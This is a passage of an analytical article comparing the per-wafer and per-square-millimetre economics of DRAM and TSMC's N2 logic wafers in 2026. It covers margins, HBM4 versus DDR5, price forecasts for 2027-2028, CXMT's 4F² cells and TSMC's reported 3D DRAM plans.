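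TSMC has also been raising its prices. Wang reported in *Weekly news roundup* in September 2025 that the company would charge up to 10 per cent more in 2026. A post on the forum SemiWiki cited media reports of increases of 5 to 10 per cent for processes below 5 nm. It is unclear whether the $30,000 figure includes these increases. If it does not, N2 could cost as much as $33,000 per wafer, or $0.467 per square millimetre, and N3 up to $22,000, or $0.311.

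The chart's conclusion about 1b would still hold after such an increase. To match the chart's $0.654 per square millimetre, an N2 wafer would have to sell for $46,200, which would take five successive rises of 10 per cent. After deducting losses from the DRAM side, the matching price is $38,900, which would take three. With both the losses and the $32 contract price, it is $51,800. DRAM prices are far more likely to change the result than TSMC's. A fall in the DDR5 contract price from $32 to $18.50 would bring a 1b wafer level with N2 after losses, and DDR5 was cheaper than that as recently as the last quarter of 2025.

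### Revenue per wafer

Company accounts allow a check that does not depend on the price or density of any particular chip. TrendForce put Samsung's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $72.8 billion and SK hynix's at $55.3 billion. In February, Burch estimated their capacity at about 680,000 and 620,000 wafers a month, or 2.04 million and 1.86 million a quarter. Dividing revenue by capacity gives about $35,700 per wafer for Samsung and $29,800 for SK hynix. The average for the two is $32,900, or $0.465 per square millimetre.

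This calculation assumes that both companies ran their factories at full capacity, had the same capacity as in February, and sold about as much as they made in the quarter. The last assumption is reasonable because DRAM makers had very little stock left. At the 95 per cent utilisation that Patel and colleagues gave for a strong boom, the average would be $34,600. Any capacity added since February would lower the average.

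Revenue per wafer is harder to calculate for the whole industry. OpenAI's 900,000 wafers a month would reportedly be 40 per cent of world output, which implies a total of 2.25 million a month. At that output, the industry's quarterly revenue of $192.6 billion comes to about $28,500 per wafer, slightly less than for N2. But the 40 per cent refers to future capacity, so the actual number of wafers was probably smaller and revenue per wafer higher.

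The accounts give $32,900 per wafer, well below the $51,800 for a wafer of 1b DDR5 at contract prices, mostly because the average wafer produces fewer bits. At the average price of $1.90 per gigabit, $32,900 corresponds to about 17,300 gigabits, whereas a wafer of 1b DDR5 produces about 25,900 after losses. HBM lowers the average because a wafer of it yields only a third as many bits. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that the three large makers had allocated between 18 and 28 per cent of their DRAM capacity to HBM. If the share is 23 per cent, the average falls to about 21,900 gigabits per wafer.

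Older processes can account for the remaining difference, which implies that the average die stores 0.34 Gb/mm². That is between Micron's 1a (0.315) and 1b (0.436), about what one would expect from companies still making several generations of DRAM at once. The chart's figure for 1b is therefore compatible with the companies' revenue, but the chart shows some of the best silicon the DRAM makers sell.

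Sources disagree about the price of HBM, which affects this reconciliation. Tom's Hardware, reporting on Micron's August presentation at the Hot Chips conference, wrote that HBM sells for about five times as much per bit as DDR5. TechInsights put the two prices per bit nearly equal in the second quarter. With 23 per cent of the wafers, HBM would supply about 9 per cent of the bits. If those bits cost five times as much as the others, an overall average of $1.90 per gigabit would mean ordinary DRAM sold for $1.40, far below its contract price.

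The third-quarter figures fit parity better than the fivefold premium, which probably dates from 2025, before DDR5 prices rose sharply. The newest HBM may be an exception. According to TrendForce, growing shipments of HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, raised Samsung's average selling price. HBM also uses more silicon with every generation. Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design at Micron, told the conference that the ratio of three to one came from comparing HBM3E with DDR5 and was "definitely not getting better". Each wafer moved to HBM4 will therefore produce even fewer bits, which must sell for a higher price per bit for the wafer to earn as much as before.

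TSMC's average revenue per wafer must be well below the DRAM makers' $32,900, because it also sells wafers on N3, N5, N7 and older processes, all of which cost less than those on N2, its newest. TSMC's revenue includes masks and packaging too, but these would have to bring in an implausible amount to lift the average above the price of an N2 wafer. The average DRAM wafer therefore brings in about as much as an N2 wafer and considerably more than TSMC's average wafer.

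PSMC, a small Taiwanese chipmaker, sells its own DRAM and also makes DRAM for others as a foundry, so its results offer a rare comparison of the two businesses. In the third quarter, revenue from its own products rose 74 per cent, while revenue from both businesses together rose 47 per cent, so foundry revenue must have risen by less than 47 per cent. Part of the difference could come from the number of wafers each business processed. But we would also expect such a difference if the owner of the chips keeps most of the gain when memory prices rise and the foundry gets a smaller share.

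### Margins and production costs

DRAM's lead is larger in profit than in revenue, because a DRAM wafer appears to cost much less to make than an N2 wafer. Neither cost is public, but gross margins, the share of revenue left after production costs, allow a rough estimate.

According to a press report that TrendForce summarised, Micron's gross margin was 56 per cent in the quarter from September to November 2025, and the company expected 67 per cent in the next quarter, which would put it ahead of TSMC. Making the chips therefore took 44 per cent of revenue in the autumn quarter. The contract price of DDR5 has roughly tripled since then. If Micron's average price also tripled and its cost per bit stayed the same, that cost would now be about 15 per cent of revenue and the gross margin about 85 per cent. Micron also sells flash storage and HBM, whose prices have moved differently, so the true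 margin could be several percentage points higher or lower.

A consultant quoted by Burch said the makers earned the extra money with "no new factories, no new shipping, no new nothing."

TechInsights' profit forecast is consistent with margins of this size. It expects Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, an average of $567 billion a year. Their combined DRAM revenue in the third quarter was $167.9 billion, an annual rate of $672 billion. If revenue stayed at that level, the forecast average would imply an operating margin of about 84 per cent. TechInsights also expects the three companies to generate about $300 billion in free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, 65 per cent more than in the whole of the previous decade.

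At 15 per cent of the Korean companies' $32,900 per wafer, production costs come to about $5,000 a wafer, including packaging and testing. Evidence from the 2023 slump suggests that this is at least the right order of magnitude. At the DDR4 price in September 2023, a wafer of 1z silicon brought in only about $2,600 after losses, and all three large makers were cutting output.

If Micron's gross margin was still below TSMC's at 56 per cent but would exceed it at 67 per cent, TSMC's was somewhere between the two. At that margin, a $30,000 N2 wafer costs TSMC between $9,900 and $13,200 to process. This range assumes that N2 is as profitable as the company's other processes. It could well be less profitable in its first full year, while TSMC is still paying for new machines, and the cost would then be higher.

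| | Average DRAM wafer | N2 wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $32,900 | $30,000 |
| Production cost | About $5,000 | $9,900–13,200 |
| Gross profit | About $28,000 | $16,800–20,100 |
| Gross profit per mm² | About $0.40 | $0.24–0.28 |

On these estimates, a DRAM maker earned 1.4 to 1.7 times as much gross profit per wafer as TSMC did on N2, even though its revenue per wafer was only 10 per cent higher. A DRAM wafer would have to cost about $12,800 to produce, two and a half times the estimate, for the profit to fall to the top of TSMC's range.

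### Logic sold as finished chips

Logic is worth far more than DRAM per square millimetre once a designer has turned it into a product.

Epoch AI's breakdown of component costs suggests that an accelerator's designer has to add only a little to the price before logic earns more per square millimetre than DRAM. In late 2025, logic dies made up 13 per cent of spending on components for AI chips. If an accelerator's parts cost $100 in total, the logic cost $13 and everything else cost $87. Subtracting that $87 from the accelerator's selling price gives the revenue from the logic.

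If the foundry charged the N5 price of $0.23 per square millimetre for that logic, the logic would have to bring in 2.8 times its cost, or about $37, to be worth as much as 1b DRAM at the chart's $0.654. Adding the $87 for the other parts gives a selling price of $124, only 24 per cent more than all the parts cost. Matching DRAM at the contract price would take a markup of 36 per cent. If the designer charged twice the cost of the parts, the logic would be worth $2.00 per square millimetre, and at three times the cost it would be worth nearly $3.80. These amounts also have to pay for the design, the software and the designer's profit.

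The same conclusion holds when the accelerator's price is spread over its memory as well as its logic. Sreeramaneni said that memory takes up about eight times the area of the GPU dies in a package with two GPUs, the processors that do an accelerator's calculations. Epoch AI's spending figures implied roughly five to nine times. At eight times, two GPU dies of 800 mm² each would come with about 12,800 mm² of memory, for a total of 14,400 mm². At an illustrative price of $30,000, the accelerator would bring in $18.75 per square millimetre of logic, or $2.08 per square millimetre of all its silicon. The price would have to fall below about $12,600 before the package brought in less per square millimetre than 1b DRAM sold as DDR5.

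Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that AI most benefits suppliers that turn scarce, expensive silicon into systems whose buyers do not negotiate over the cost per transistor. In logic chips, most of that gain goes to the companies that design and sell the accelerators.

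## October to December 2026: prices, new supply and TSMC's reported interest in memory

DRAM prices kept rising in the last quarter of 2026, though more slowly than before. In November, TrendForce forecast that prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028. On that forecast, 1b DRAM would remain worth more than twice as much per square millimetre as N2 until at least the end of 2027. DRAM's high value is attracting new supply. The large makers are opening factories, China's CXMT is expanding quickly, and TSMC has reportedly considered making DRAM.

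### Prices after the chart

TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter, and by 15 to 20 per cent with HBM included, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Its third-quarter forecast had been 13 to 18 per cent, or 8 to 13 per cent with HBM. HBM therefore lowered the forecast average in the third quarter but raised it in the fourth. If HBM brings in a tenth of DRAM revenue, the midpoints of the fourth-quarter forecasts imply a rise of about 60 per cent in its average price in three months, partly because the newer HBM4 costs more than HBM3E.

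TrendForce gave the same fourth-quarter figures on 1 December, as reported in 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). It said price rises were held back by the limits in long-term agreements, which covered nearly half of all purchases, and by how little more PC and phone makers could afford. If prices on the capped half could not rise at all, the other half would have to rise by 20 to 30 per cent to produce the forecast average of 10 to 15 per cent, so the market may have been tighter than that average suggests. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, describes the limits as a price range, which implies a floor as well as a ceiling, so these contracts could also slow a fall in prices.

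PC memory prices rose faster than the average even though PC sales were shrinking. 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026) reports a TrendForce estimate that notebook shipments would fall by 9 per cent in the fourth quarter, after a 14 per cent drop in the third. PC makers were still buying heavily because they expected supply to be tight in 2027.

Spot buyers were more cautious, and in late November buyers of consumer DRAM preferred to use up their stocks, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). Shop prices nevertheless stayed at record levels. In *RAM-Preise*, Jakobi (2026) found 32 gigabytes of DDR5 from about €490 in December, or €1.61 per gigabit without Germany's 19 per cent VAT. That price includes the module and the retailer's margin, but is still far above the N2 threshold of $0.97 per gigabit.

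Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cited industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with other reports from the period. TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing, and its revenue forecasts imply the same. They put 2026 revenue at about $682 billion, which leaves roughly $238 billion for the fourth quarter, 24 per cent more than in the third. To reach that with prices up by 15 to 20 per cent, makers would have to ship 3 to 7 per cent more bits. Han's sources were probably describing the supply that reached module makers and other small buyers, since the leading makers were moving capacity to servers.

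### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported TrendForce's 18 November DRAM price forecast for each quarter of 2027. The table applies the forecast to the third-quarter contract price of $32 for a 16 Gb DDR5 chip.

| Quarter | Forecast rise | Price of a 16 Gb chip | Value of 1b per mm² | Relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
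| Fourth quarter 2026 | 10–15% | $35–37 | $0.96–1.00 | 2.3–2.4 |
| First quarter 2027 | 5–10% | $37–40 | $1.01–1.10 | 2.4–2.6 |
| Second quarter 2027 | 3–8% | $38–44 | $1.04–1.19 | 2.4–2.8 |
| Third quarter 2027 | 0–5% | $38–46 | $1.04–1.25 | 2.4–2.9 |
| Fourth quarter 2027 | 0–5% | $38–48 | $1.04–1.31 | 2.4–3.1 |

Counterpoint was more cautious, expecting smaller increases up to the first quarter of 2027, then stable prices from around the middle of that year.

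TrendForce moved closer to that view a week later. On 25 November it lowered its forecast for DRAM revenue in 2027 to $1.153 trillion, still 69 per cent more than in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). It now thought contract prices might not rise in the second half of 2027, which would leave the chip at $38 to $44. In July it had expected prices to rise throughout 2027.

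The immediate reason was that some Chinese cloud companies had cut the amount of server memory they planned to buy for 2027 outside their long-term agreements. North American cloud companies quickly bought that memory, so total demand barely changed. But suppliers and customers had begun to review their plans for 2027 and 2028. They were unsure how the US midterm elections would affect data-centre construction, and whether Nvidia would keep financing "neoclouds", the smaller companies that rent out AI computing. New US rules also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres they rent.

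On 27 November TrendForce published two scenarios. In its base case, contract prices for all types of DRAM start to fall in the first quarter of 2028, as server shipments grow more slowly and the supply of bits keeps increasing. In its pessimistic case, server makers cut purchases and run down stocks, and conventional DRAM prices start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027, then fall faster in 2028.

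Investment banks had also become less optimistic about the period after 2027. Goldman Sachs cut its share-price targets for Samsung and SK hynix, although it thought 2027 might bring the tightest DRAM supply in 15 years, according to a summary linked from 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026) reported that GF Securities had also lowered its 2027 price forecast.

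### What would reverse the comparison

DRAM would have to fall 35 per cent from the chart's $1.50 per gigabit, to $0.97, for 1b to sell for the same price per square millimetre as a $30,000 N2 wafer. Deducting wafer edges and failed dies makes the required fall smaller, but contract prices would have to fall much further than the chart's price.

| Starting price | Per Gb | Fall needed, whole wafer | Fall needed, after losses |
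|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | $1.50 | 35% | 23% |
| DDR5 contract price, third quarter 2026 | $2.00 | 51% | 42% |
| TrendForce's 18 November forecast for the end of 2027 | $2.38–3.01 | 59–68% | 51–62% |

Neither of TrendForce's scenarios has DRAM prices falling this far before 2028, but falls of this size are normal for DRAM. The contract price of DDR4 dropped by 68 per cent in the two years to September 2023, or about 13 per cent a quarter. If DDR5 began to fall at that rate in the first quarter of 2028, from a price of between $38 and $48 a chip, it would reach the after-losses threshold of $18.50 between the first and third quarters of 2029. In the pessimistic case, it could reach that threshold around the end of 2028.

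The spot price could cross much earlier. At the same rate of decline, the eTT price would fall from $24.80 in September 2026 to $18.50 in two quarters. Redrawing the chart with spot prices might therefore put N2 ahead while large buyers were still paying far more for DRAM under contract.

Denser DRAM could delay the date when DRAM again sells for less per square millimetre than N2, and further price rises at TSMC would bring it forward. The 1c generation, at roughly 0.54 Gb/mm², would match N2 when DRAM falls to about $0.79 per gigabit, before losses.

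### HBM4 or DDR5

TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. HBM needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same number of bits, so the calculation uses a third of 1b's density, or about 0.145 Gb/mm². At that density, HBM4 would sell for $0.44 to $0.80 per square millimetre, before subtracting the cost of stacking. That ranges from barely above N2's price to nearly twice it.

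At both ends of its price range, HBM4 earns less per wafer than DDR5 does at contract prices. An HBM4 wafer sold at $3 per gigabit earns as much as a DDR5 wafer sold at $1.00, and at $5.50 it earns as much as DDR5 at $1.83. DDR5 was already at about $2.00 in the third quarter of 2026. HBM4 would have to sell for $7 to $9 to earn as much per wafer as DDR5 at the prices TrendForce forecasts for the end of 2027. A maker that cared only about next quarter's revenue per wafer would choose DDR5, and the cost of stacking HBM4 is another reason to do so.

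The factor of three may be too low for HBM4. DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will take 22 per cent of the three large makers' wafers by the end of 2026 and supply 9 per cent of all bits. On these figures, an average wafer of other DRAM would produce 2.9 times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, up from 2.5 times at the end of 2025. That average includes older, less dense processes, so the gap between HBM and 1b DDR5 is probably wider.

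TrendForce compared revenue per wafer using die sizes, yields and prices, and found that DDR5 server modules overtook HBM in the first quarter of 2026. HBM fell behind because the makers set its price once a year, while conventional DRAM contracts followed the market every quarter. According to TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026), the makers tried in talks over 2027 supplies to raise prices until HBM earned as much per wafer as conventional DRAM. At that spring's DDR5 prices, HBM would have to sell for $5 to $6.40 per gigabit to match conventional DRAM. The makers would achieve that only near the top of the $3 to $5.50 range.

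TrendForce still expected in June that HBM would take 30 per cent of the wafers by the end of 2027. Makers have sensible reasons to accept less money per wafer for a while. A price fixed for a year protects them if DDR5 prices fall. HBM4 at $5.50 earns more per wafer than DDR5 once DDR5 drops below $1.83, only 8 per cent under its price in the third quarter of 2026. The makers also want to keep Nvidia as a customer. Raising HBM's share of wafers from 22 to 30 per cent would also cut the share left for everything else by a tenth, which helps keep DDR5 expensive. TechInsights expects HBM to regain a price premium over conventional DRAM as AI demand grows.

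### New factories, converted lines and CXMT

By July 2026, all three large makers were adding capacity, moving to newer processes and opening new factories, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), which described Micron as the most aggressive in changing processes. Micron also bought a factory site in Taiwan from PSMC for $1.8 billion, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, which was a quicker way to expand than building from nothing. TrendForce expects the supply of bits to grow strongly every year from 2026 to 2028.

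Converting existing lines is faster still, but it mostly moves the shortage to other buyers. Makers have been shifting capacity to server memory and phasing out GDDR6, an older type used in graphics cards. The supply of PC memory could therefore shrink in 2027 even as total output grows. The Taiwanese companies Nanya and Winbond have filled part of the gap in memory for televisions, routers and similar products. Conversion also runs into limits outside the wafer lines. 蘇 lists shortages of components and of packaging and testing capacity as reasons supply still didn't match server customers' orders.

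China's CXMT is freer to add supply because its share is small. It supplied about 10 per cent of the world's DRAM in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4 per cent, according to Parekh. Its 16 Gb die is almost twice the size of Samsung's, so its silicon matches N2's price per square millimetre only when DRAM sells for $1.78 per gigabit. At the contract price of $2.00, it would be worth $0.48 per square millimetre. CXMT could therefore earn more per square millimetre than TSMC charges for N2, despite being two generations behind, if it discounted the contract price by no more than 11 per cent. In early 2025, when DRAM sold for $0.36 per gigabit, the same silicon was worth less than $0.09 per square millimetre.

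CXMT is also trying to raise its density with a new cell layout called 4F². Engineers express the area of a memory cell as a multiple of F², where F is the size of the smallest feature the process can make. Today's cells occupy 6F². A 4F² cell stands its transistor upright beneath the capacitor, so it takes up a third less area at the same F. The amplifiers and other circuits do not shrink. If CXMT's cells fill about the same share of the die as Samsung's, its density would rise by about a quarter, to roughly 0.30 Gb/mm², close to that of Micron's 1a process.

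第一财经 reported in October that CXMT's 4F² layout was close to use and aimed at high-end server memory. Micron's president and chief technology officer replied that Micron had studied 4F² for 20 years without finding a workable way to keep shrinking it. Micron has an interest in playing down a rival's process, but its objection concerns later generations, and CXMT could still gain a useful amount from one generation.

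The effect on prices depends on who will buy the chips. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Acer, HP and Asus have begun to use CXMT memory in some products. EconoTimes wrote in November that most of China's planned new chipmaking capacity should be available within two years and could lower DRAM contract prices. That timing fits TrendForce's forecast that prices will fall in 2028.

### TSMC and 3D DRAM

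In early November, Liu reported in The Information that TSMC was considering making advanced memory (*TSMC Weighs Making Advanced Memory Chips to Capture More AI Spending*). Liu cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter, who said TSMC had recently begun planning a type of memory called 3D DRAM at the request of Nvidia, its biggest customer.

Nvidia had reason to ask, since TrendForce estimated in June that the large makers could supply only about 60 per cent of the low-power DRAM it needed. Parekh adds that, according to the report, TSMC could build new factories or buy and convert an old one, and that the executive leading the work had previously run Micron's operations in Taiwan.

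TSMC responded that it was a dedicated foundry whose mission was to be the "trusted technology and capacity provider of the global logic IC industry". Tom's Hardware's *TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request* treated this as a denial in effect, but Parekh did not. The statement doesn't mention DRAM or Nvidia, and a company can study a product without having decided to make it, so the statement and the report could both be accurate. Hsiao (2026), in *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia*, found that people in Taiwan's chip industry thought TSMC was unlikely to move into memory on a large scale in the near term.

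Ordinary DRAM has a single layer of cells. 3D DRAM stacks several layers within one die, usually with the capacitors laid on their sides. HBM stacks finished dies, each with a single layer of cells. A 3D die could gain capacity from extra layers instead of smaller cells, avoiding the difficulty of shrinking the capacitor, but each wafer would take longer to process. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are also developing 3D DRAM, and volume production may still be years away.

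TSMC cannot simply run DRAM through an N2 factory. A logic process has no step that resembles making DRAM's deep, narrow capacitors. Processor transistors have to switch fast, while the transistor in a DRAM cell has above all to leak very little. Advanced logic also needs more than a dozen layers of wiring and DRAM only a few, so a logic factory has too many of some machines and too few of others for making DRAM. TSMC made standard memory chips from the 1990s and reported revenue from them until 2008, but DRAM has gone through many process generations since. 3D DRAM may suit a newcomer better, because the established makers also have to develop much of the process from scratch.

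The price gap shows why Nvidia might want such a deal. Suppose TSMC could match the density and yield of 1b, and charged Nvidia $30,000 for a DRAM wafer, the same as for N2. Each wafer would provide about 25,900 usable gigabits. Before packaging and testing, each gigabit would cost Nvidia $1.16, 42 per cent below the third-quarter contract price of DDR5. Most of the gain would go to Nvidia because it would own the chips. PSMC's results suggest that the customer gains most when a foundry makes DRAM for others. TSMC would bear the risk that DRAM prices fall before the factory opens.

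### How long the shortage will last

The DRAM makers predict the longest shortage. SK hynix expects 2027 to be the worst year and does not expect prices to start returning to normal until 2030. Micron expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028, and customers to pay more than they did in 2026. The chairman of Adata, which makes memory modules, spoke of another ten years of shortage.

Jason Chen, chairman and chief executive of the PC maker Acer, dismissed such forecasts in remarks published by Tom's Hardware on 21 September, the day after the chart appeared. Chen said the memory makers wanted to protect their margins for as long as possible, "so they keep putting out the message" that prices will stay high for years. He argued that memory was already plentiful apart from some high-end parts, and that cheaper Chinese chips would disrupt the market. He expected PC prices to rise another 5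 to 20 per cent towards the end of 2026, level off in the first half of 2027 and then fall.

The makers have margins to protect. When Micron made its forecast, it also reported a record gross margin of 86.25 per cent, close to the 85 per cent estimated above from the rise in DDR5 prices. Customers who expect years of scarcity are also more likely to sign long agreements at today's prices. Chen has an interest too, since Acer buys memory and would like suppliers to think it can wait. But a PC maker gains little from telling the public that PCs will soon be cheaper, which makes the remark somewhat more credible.

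Chen's claim that memory was plentiful looks weak for late 2026. TrendForce put the rise in PC memory prices at 13 to 18 per cent that quarter, while PC makers competed for supply. Large customers were also committing money in the expectation that memory would be scarce. SK hynix had sold its output through 2029 and Samsung through 2027, according to Parekh, and Apple had taken on $33 billion of new purchase commitments to secure supplies. But buyers who feared a shortage may have ordered more than they needed, as they did when they placed double and triple orders during the pandemic.

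For the shortage to last until 2030, demand must also outgrow all the capacity now being added. Tom's Hardware supported the long forecasts by saying that the factories under construction would not open until the 2030s, but TrendForce expected all three makers to start up new factories in 2026, and Counterpoint expects most to begin production in 2028. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) compares TrendForce's forecast with the makers' own. TrendForce sells its research to both buyers and sellers, so it has less reason than either to favour one side. Its base case is that prices will fall only a few months later than Chen expects and about two years earlier than SK hynix expects. But TrendForce already changed its forecast once, between July and November, after a modest cut in Chinese orders that other customers immediately took up.
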